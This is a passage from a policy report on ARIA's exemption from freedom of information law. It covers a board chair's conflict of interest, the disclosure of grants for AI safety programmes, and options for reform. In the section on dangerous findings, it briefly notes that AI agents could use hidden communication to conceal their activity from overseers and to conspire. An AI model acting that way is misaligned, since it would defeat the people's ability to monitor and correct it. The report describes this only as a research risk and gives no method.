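ARIA then discusses the conflict with the person and either confirms in writing that there is no problem or proposes a plan to manage it. The person may have to withdraw from some business, or a colleague without a conflict may shadow their decisions to confirm that they followed the proper process. If they can't agree on a plan, ARIA settles it in consultation with the chief executive or a non-executive member.

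That procedure is reasonable for an employee but awkward for the chair, who leads the board and appoints the chief executive, so it made sense for the sponsor department to assess Clifford's case. Nobody has published when he first told ARIA about Anthropic or when his talks with the company began. Under ARIA's policy, his duty to disclose could have arisen some time before 31 July.

ARIA publishes some outside interests in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), which it promises to update every quarter. In January 2026 Clifford was a director of Entrepreneurs First, which invests in start-ups. Max Jaderberg, another board member, was president of Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, and Nick McKeown advised the AI company AI21. ARIA was therefore used to board members with commercial interests in its fields, and it would struggle to recruit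 experts if it banned them. Clifford's case was harder because he was the chair and his new job was to deal with governments.

Programme directors have outside roles too. Mark Symes, who runs the climate-cooling programme, is a director of Clyde Hydrogen Systems. David Dalrymple, listed as a programme director working on AI, gives unpaid advice to several AI organisations.

The register has several gaps. ARIA collects details of personal shareholdings and relatives' interests but does not publish them. The January edition still listed Clifford as the prime minister's adviser on AI, although he had left that post the year before. It listed 14 programme directors, but Ilan Gur, then chief executive, had told MPs four months earlier that there were 16. It did not include Nathan Wolfe, whom Gur had introduced to the MPs as a new director. He may have left, or ARIA may have omitted him by mistake.

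The register also does not record how anyone handled an interest. It can show that a director advises a company, but not whether the director withdrew when ARIA considered an application from that company.

### Programme directors who leave

A programme director's next job could be a bigger problem than the chair's, because programme directors choose which organisations receive money. Gur told MPs that they face "uncertainty around what is next". A director who hopes to work for a particular company has a reason to favour its application.

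At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025, Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a director from joining an organisation they had funded. Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that ARIA was still developing its policy on departures. When Malthouse asked what would happen if someone left for an organisation to which they had given "10 million quid", Gur did not identify any existing restriction.

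The rule Gur had in mind would require a director who began talking to an organisation about a job to tell ARIA immediately and withdraw from decisions about that organisation. He planned to take the policy to the board about four weeks later, but did not know whether members would approve it then. He expected no director to leave for at least 18 months (until March 2027), though he accepted that someone might go sooner.

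ARIA does not seem to have published a finished policy on departures, although the board may have adopted one privately.

The rule that Gur described would cover a director who is already negotiating a job with a company, but not one who funds a company generously in the hope of an offer a year later. ARIA could require a waiting period before directors join organisations they have funded. But directors are specialists, and in a narrow field ARIA may fund most of the places where they could work, so a long wait could put off the people ARIA most wants to hire. A shorter wait, with exceptions that ARIA explains publicly, might be a reasonable compromise. An obvious exception would be a director returning to a university post held before joining ARIA.

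### What freedom of information would have changed

FOIA would probably not have stopped Clifford's original arrangement. Outsiders had no particular reason to ask about Anthropic before the announcement on 2 September, nearly five weeks after officials learned of the plan. A journalist who sent a request that day might not have received a reply until 30 September, more than three weeks after Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September.

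Reporters and MPs worked much faster. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Onwurah's letter was public on the day she sent it, and Clifford decided to leave two days later. But reporters and MPs could act only once Anthropic's appointment was public. If the conflict had involved a less famous person or a private investment, there might have been no announcement.

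The exemption also does not cover the most important document, the department's assessment, because BIST itself is subject to FOIA.

| Document | Where the public can request it |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the conflict in July and August | BIST |
| Correspondence between BIST and ARIA about the safeguards | BIST |
| ARIA's fortnightly reports | BIST, which receives them |
| Clifford's disclosures to ARIA and any plan for managing the conflict | BIST, but only if it has copies |
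| Board papers and records of who withdrew from discussions | BIST, but only if it has copies |
| ARIA's licence with Anthropic | BIST, but only if it has a copy |

BIST may have some of the board papers through the official who observes board meetings. It could still withhold some of them, either as frank advice or as personal information whose release would break data protection law. It would have a weaker argument for withholding the safeguards, since McDonald has already described them.

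Bringing ARIA under FOIA would mainly help people who want to check whether the safeguards worked. They could ask ARIA when Clifford disclosed his talks with Anthropic, which board papers he received afterwards and which discussions he left. ARIA might remove commercial details and personal information, but it would find it difficult to present a list of dates and recusals as a trade secret. The EIR would not cover these records.

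The case also shows that the prospect of disclosure is a limited deterrent. Officials approved the August arrangement even though their department was already subject to FOIA. They may have expected little interest in it or believed it was defensible.

ARIA could fill much of the gap without a change in the law by adding a list of recusals to its quarterly register. Each entry would need only a name, a date, the outside interest and the general subject of the decision. ARIA could delay any entry that would reveal a confidential negotiation. Its oversight committee's advice on outdoor experiments and the chief executive's replies, which ARIA already publishes, are longer and more sensitive than these entries would be.

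## Deciding what a public AI safety programme should disclose

ARIA's AI safety programmes mostly produce mathematics and software, so the Environmental Information Regulations would seldom help anyone seeking documents about them. The two main programmes, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, have budgets of £59 million and nearly £50 million. Both involve security flaws and AI companies, so ARIA has better reasons for some secrecy here than in most of its research.

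### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI tries to make AI systems prove that their work is safe. People and AI together write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. An AI system then designs a controller for the grid and a proof that, in the model, the controller meets the specification. A small, separate program checks the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to trust the model and the specification, because a proof about an inaccurate model guarantees little about the real grid.

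David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme. Nora Ammann writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that he originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should work only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. ARIA planned to fund the mathematical tools, give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the AI, and test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, according to its page on the funded projects, also titled *Safeguarded AI*.

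ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on ARIA's website, that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have selected no team. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive. The money went to the mathematical tools instead.

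ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on energy, medicine and other applications, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann thought early international agreement about gatekeepers had become less likely, so she gave up on it and aimed to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

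The programme now has eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, according to its main web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams use AI to write software along with proofs that it is secure. Such proofs used to be extremely slow to produce. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year, according to the programme's call for proposals, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

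The call set out an eight-week cycle. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. The attacks matter because a component can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification omits something.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds ways for AI agents to make deals with one another safely. Its director, Alex Obadia, previously co-founded Flashbots, which builds software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Under the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), making agents clever and obedient is left to the AI industry, and the programme aims to make their dealings secure even if the agents are "'stupid' and 'misaligned'". For example, a person's agent could show their financial history to a lender and then get proof that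 the lender has deleted it.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page describes the programme's three parts. One is the Arena, a series of open competitions with a prize pool of several million pounds. The other two fund free software tools and basic theory.

The first call offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) planned for four to six teams on tooling, plus three research centres and four to twelve smaller teams on theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists seven tooling projects but mentions only two theory teams. ARIA calls this a starting point and will add teams every quarter. It has not said whether it received too few good theory proposals or was saving money for later rounds.

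### What an outsider can find out about the money

Finding out who received money is easy. ARIA names the project and its leader for each of 22 theory awards in Safeguarded AI, and does the same for the Scaling Trust tooling projects.

The amounts take more work to find. ARIA's quarterly lists give the value of most awards, and some recipients publish their own figures. The University of Oxford, for example, reported £682,000 for a theory project on probability. But it is hard to see how ARIA divided Safeguarded AI's £59 million. The table compares what ARIA announced with what happened. The theory figures come from Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and the infrastructure figures from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, both notices from a government-backed network that advertises research funding. The figures for social and legal questions come from two older versions of ARIA's programme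 page, both titled *Safeguarded AI*.

| Part of the programme | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year, for 10–16 awards | 22 projects |
| Infrastructure and user interfaces | £14.2 million for 3–6 teams | ARIA had allocated all the tooling money by May 2026 |
| Social and legal questions | £3.4 million | Six teams |
| AI development | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | ARIA cancelled the award and moved the money to tooling |
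| Cybersecurity | £20 million for 3–6 building teams and one red team | Eight projects, worth £22 million |

These sums total £61.1 million, already more than the £59 million headline figure. They exclude theory work after the first year and the nine teams that, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), worked on the original applications. ARIA may have awarded less than it planned in some areas, or it may have raised the total without changing the headline figure. Neither would be improper, but a one-page budget listing the original plan, the changes and the current commitments would show what happened.

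The cybersecurity budget may also grow. ARIA was still accepting proposals in the autumn and expected to notify the next applicants on 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

### Reasons, rejections and failures

ARIA explains how it chooses projects but not why it chose a particular one. Its selection procedure, ARIA (2024), requires the programme director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, to assess each full proposal. The experts score proposals but cannot approve or reject them. The director then recommends a set of projects in writing and defends it at a meeting, and the chief executive approves the final choice. A written justification should therefore exist for every set of awards, but ARIA keeps it internal. Each page of the procedure is marked "Not for public distribution", although ARIA's calls for proposals link to it.

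The cancelled £18 million competition had extra safeguards. ARIA planned for the director and reviewers to meet the shortlisted applicants and discuss their governance as well as their technical plans. It had also offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The archived notice of the competition does not include what that first stage cost or whether ARIA could use any of the work.

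Rejected proposals are the largest gap in disclosure. Applicants have a good claim to privacy, since a proposal may contain their best unpublished idea. But ARIA can describe rejections without identifying anyone, as it did in *Scoping Our Planet seeds general feedback* (2024). There it told unsuccessful climate researchers that many proposals had not shown why ordinary funders would turn them down, or how success would change conventional thinking. A similar note for each AI safety call, with the number of applications, would help future applicants and show MPs how strong the competition was.

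ARIA is much better at explaining changes of direction, and does so more frankly than most public funders. The interview about the £18 million award named the people who made the decision and described how quickly they made it. ARIA also admitted that AI progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The Scaling Trust thesis has a log of changes, including the removal of AI game theory as a main research area.

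Still, ARIA wrote these accounts itself. Dalrymple attributed the cancellation to progress in AI, and outsiders cannot check whether weak applications also contributed. ARIA did not give a reason for his change of role, though an employer should not have to publish every personal reason for a job change. He has since discussed the state of the programme on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Alignment with Awakening*, where he also described a turn away from formal verification towards moral philosophy. The episode is a useful second source on the programme.

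Failures of individual projects are harder to find. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) says that the agency introduced yearly evaluations of its programmes in 2025–26, but the section on performance does not include their findings. ARIA also said it might extend a few of the original application projects that had made "exceptional progress", and would contact those teams directly. Readers could guess that the others did less well, though some may not have suited the new focus on cybersecurity. A decision on whether each infrastructure team can continue is due after 12 months. Whether ARIA publishes those decisions, with a sentence or two explaining each, would be a good test of its openness about failure.

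### Comparing the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's own AI safety body, studies the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them. It used to belong to DSIT, but its government web page, AI Security Institute, describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. FOIA covers government departments, so people could send requests about AISI to DSIT and can now send them to the Cabinet Office.

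In September 2024 someone asked DSIT about a conference that AISI was holding in San Francisco, including who was invited and how much public money it would use. DSIT replied within a week, classing its answer as "partially disclosed" (*FOI2024-00412*, 2024). It explained how people could ask to take part but withheld individual invitees' names as personal data, and it had not yet settled the budget for AISI's attendance. The same month, another requester learned from DSIT's *Response* (2024) that the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 had cost the department £27.7 million. DSIT took 18 days to answer that request.

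These requests were modest, and they show little about how AISI would respond to a request for its tests of an AI model. But they do show that a public AI safety body can operate while answering questions about its spending.

FOIA does not guarantee a prompt answer. In February 2026 the regulator ruled that DSIT had missed the 20-day deadline for a request on an unspecified subject (ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI is inside government, but that has not made it consistently easier to question than ARIA, whose chief executive appeared before a Lords committee on 8 September.

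AISI also funds outside research. According to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Arthur Griffin, 2026), its Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, from more than 800 applications. About one application in 13 therefore succeeded. The applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. ARIA disclosed a comparable figure for Scoping Our Planet only after someone made an EIR request and asked for an internal review.

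ARIA and AISI have overlapping interests. AISI's projects include mathematics and learning theory, and ARIA funds a project called Learning-Theoretic AI Safety. The two signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025. There is no clear public evidence that they have paid for the same project, but they could each fund different parts of a team's work without listing the other's share. The agreement might explain how they avoid paying twice. ARIA does not have to release it, but anyone could ask the Cabinet Office for AISI's copy.

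### Dangerous findings

The red team in the cybersecurity projects will try to break software that may protect important systems. One suggested target is SSH, which administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. If the team found a serious flaw in a widely used component, and ARIA released the report before anyone had fixed the flaw, criminals could break into a very large number of machines.

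This is a good argument for secrecy, and AI has strengthened it. An attacker used to need considerable skill to turn a vague description of a flaw into a working attack. According to the call for proposals, one AI model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, so a small hint may now be enough. An official who removed the attack code from a document but left in the name of the faulty component could still help an attacker do real damage.

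FOIA already has exemptions that would cover most of this. A public body can withhold information to protect national security, prevent crime or avoid endangering people. It can also refuse to confirm whether it holds the information, which would help if somebody asked for a list of unrepaired flaws. These exemptions require a public-interest test, but a regulator is very unlikely to order the release of a working attack on software still in use.

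In November 2025, for example, the ICO let DSIT withhold, on national security grounds, information connected with the 2024 general election (ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)). DSIT had refused two parts of the request on those grounds, but the complaint led it to release one of them during the investigation.

Secrecy about a flaw should also end once its owners have repaired it, so that other engineers can learn from the report. ARIA requires the cybersecurity teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, because outsiders cannot trust a proof they cannot inspect. It does not seem to have published a rule on when to release red-team reports.

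The public may also need to know how ARIA judged a danger, even if the details of the technique must stay private. The Scaling Trust thesis, for example, lists hidden communication among the new abilities that AI agents could use. Such communication might protect people's privacy, but it would also conceal the agents' activity from their overseers and might help badly behaved AI systems to conspire. ARIA could publish its assessment of that risk and the limits it put on the research without explaining how to hide a message.

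### Company secrets and dependence on AI developers

AI companies may hesitate to share unreleased models or details of their security with a body that has to answer freedom-of-information requests from competitors and journalists. ARIA could lose a valuable partner if a company feared a mistaken disclosure. No exemption within the Freedom of Information Act can remove that fear completely, because companies would have to trust ARIA's staff, the ICO and possibly a tribunal to apply it correctly.

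AISI's experience suggests that companies can tolerate this risk. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also supported it (Claire Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). They all knew, or could easily have found out, that FOIA covered AISI. Giving money is less sensitive than sharing an unreleased model, so this is only partial evidence.

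DSIT has also withheld some information about ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. The ICO agreed that the exemptions for frank discussion and commercial interests applied (ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025)).

ARIA's two programmes involve fewer company secrets than one might expect. Scaling Trust makes everything open source by default. Safeguarded AI lets the cybersecurity teams own the software they build, but ARIA can require them to release it or give the commercial rights to someone else if they have not taken steps to sell or deploy it within a year of finishing.

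ARIA's dependence on AI companies is a reason for it to be more open. It expects each cybersecurity team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle, or up to £1.4 million over about seven cycles. That is roughly half of a typical award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and some of it will probably go to the companies whose AI models the teams use. ARIA also has an unpaid partnership with Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis, is one of ARIA's outside advisers.

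Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA's free tools and examples could be "invaluable" to them. He saw this as good for everyone, because models that could write proofs would make the tools more useful. But it means that a public safety programme may help companies build more capable AI. ARIA should have weighed that effect, and the public has a fair interest in reading its assessment.

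AISI has a more obvious problem, since it accepts research money from companies whose technology it is supposed to examine. Unlike with ARIA, though, anyone can ask the Cabinet Office for the terms of those donations. The office might withhold some of them, but it would have to explain why.

### Public trust and changing politics

Trust in AI safety research depends partly on who decides what counts as safe. A proof can show that a system keeps the risk of an accident below one in a million, but people still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In the thesis, Ammann treats this as an open problem and asks how institutions can keep such decisions accountable and open to challenge. ARIA has funded six teams to study questions of this kind, and the answer should also cover the programme's own decisions.

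Defenders of the exemption could reply that deciding which mathematicians to fund is very different from deciding what risk is acceptable. They could add that angry requests and selective quotation might reduce trust in good research, as ARIA's experience with climate cooling suggests. That worry is reasonable for raw emails, but it applies much less to budgets, evaluations and records of who withdrew from a decision.

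Their political argument is better. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. A later government could decide that AI safety was a waste of money and support its case with a leaked or published review that listed a programme's failures. Researchers who expect this may avoid writing honest reviews.

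ARIA has moved towards security too, but its staff made that decision and gave technical reasons for it. This is an advantage of independence from ministers, but the exemption from FOIA contributes little to that independence. FOIA gives ministers no power over ARIA, and they can already see almost anything the agency holds. Under section 6 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA must give the Secretary of State any information they request in connection with their functions relating to ARIA, even if it has promised to keep that information confidential. The main exceptions are for data protection and legal advice. A hostile minister could therefore read an embarrassing review that had been withheld from the public.

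The exemption protects ARIA from bad publicity that might lead ministers to act. But Safeguarded AI has already announced that one of its main assumptions was wrong, and ARIA then put another £22 million into the programme's cybersecurity projects. Admitting the mistake does not seem to have hurt the programme, at least when ARIA could choose the words and the timing. Openness can also protect research from politics, because a published scientific review would make it easier for MPs to notice if a minister pressed ARIA to abandon a programme for party reasons.

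### Four rules for the same five documents

Suppose ARIA holds five documents about Safeguarded AI: a grant agreement with a start-up, a university's rejected proposal, an internal review of the programme, board minutes recording a member's conflict of interest over an AI supplier, and a red-team report on an unfixed flaw. The table shows what would probably happen to each under four rules.

The limited FOIA column assumes ministers would list ARIA only for information about its awards, spending, conflicts of interest and finished reviews. The last column assumes Parliament would write sensible exceptions into a duty to publish.

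| Document | Present position | Full FOIA | Limited FOIA | Statutory duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant agreement | ARIA names the recipient and chooses whether to publish the agreement | ARIA releases it on request, without trade secrets | Same as full FOIA | ARIA puts it online by a deadline, without trade secrets |
| Rejected proposal | ARIA keeps it private | ARIA withholds most of it, but may have to release some reasons for the rejection | FOIA does not apply | ARIA publishes only the number of proposals and common reasons for rejection |
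| Programme review | ARIA publishes its own account if it wishes | ARIA releases the facts and may withhold frank advice | Same, but only once the review is finished | ARIA publishes a summary after a fixed delay |
| Minutes on a conflict | ARIA keeps them private | ARIA releases part of them | Same as full FOIA | ARIA publishes a list of recusals |
| Report on an unrepaired flaw | ARIA and its contractor decide | ARIA withholds it, and the ICO can check the refusal | FOIA does not apply | ARIA withholds it until someone repairs the flaw |
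| Legal step | None | An order under section 4 of FOIA | An order under section 4, with a limit under section 7 | A new Act |

The dangerous report would stay private under all four rules, so protecting it is a weak reason to prefer the present one. The rules differ most over the programme review and the board minutes, which are also the most useful documents for judging whether ARIA manages its AI work well.

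Full FOIA coverage might have revealed little about ARIA's decision to cancel the £18 million competition, because ARIA made it in a conversation and a call. A requester might have received a few short emails. A duty to publish reasons for cancelling any large competition would have required ARIA to write an explanation, though in this case it wrote one anyway.

A duty to publish also helps people who would never think of making a request. But it covers only the subjects Parliament thought of in advance, and somebody has to enforce it. FOIA already has a regulator. A new duty would need one too, or people would have to go to court, which is expensive.

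### The legal steps

Ministers would list ARIA by an order under section 4 of FOIA. Section 5 lets them designate organisations that perform public functions or provide services under contract to a public authority. It covers only organisations that cannot be added under section 4, so they apparently could not use it for ARIA.

If ministers limited ARIA's entry to some kinds of information, FOIA would not apply to anything else the agency holds (section 7). ARIA would also need an approved publication scheme for the information covered, so limited FOIA would bring some of the benefits of a duty to publish without a new Act.

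How much ARIA had to disclose would depend heavily on the wording of the limit. In 2012 the Supreme Court decided that the BBC's exception for journalism, art and literature protected an internal report on its coverage of the Middle East, because the BBC held the report at least partly for journalism. If ministers excluded everything ARIA holds for choosing research, the agency could argue that this covered budgets and evaluations too, since programme directors use both to decide what to fund next. Listing the information that FOIA covers would be safer than broadly describing the exclusions.

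Ministers could also achieve some of what a duty to publish would, using powers they already have. Section 4 of the ARIA Act, which is unrelated to section 4 of FOIA, lets them attach conditions to the agency's grant. They could require the agency to publish a yearly budget for each programme, the number of applications and a summary of every evaluation. But only the department could enforce such a condition, and a later minister could drop it without asking Parliament.

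The ARIA Act also lets ministers make regulations about how the agency handles conflicts of interest among its board and committee members. These regulations could arguably require a public list of recusals. But they would not cover programme directors who do not sit on the board or a committee, even though programme directors recommend which AI safety teams receive money. Ministers would need a grant condition or a new law to cover them.
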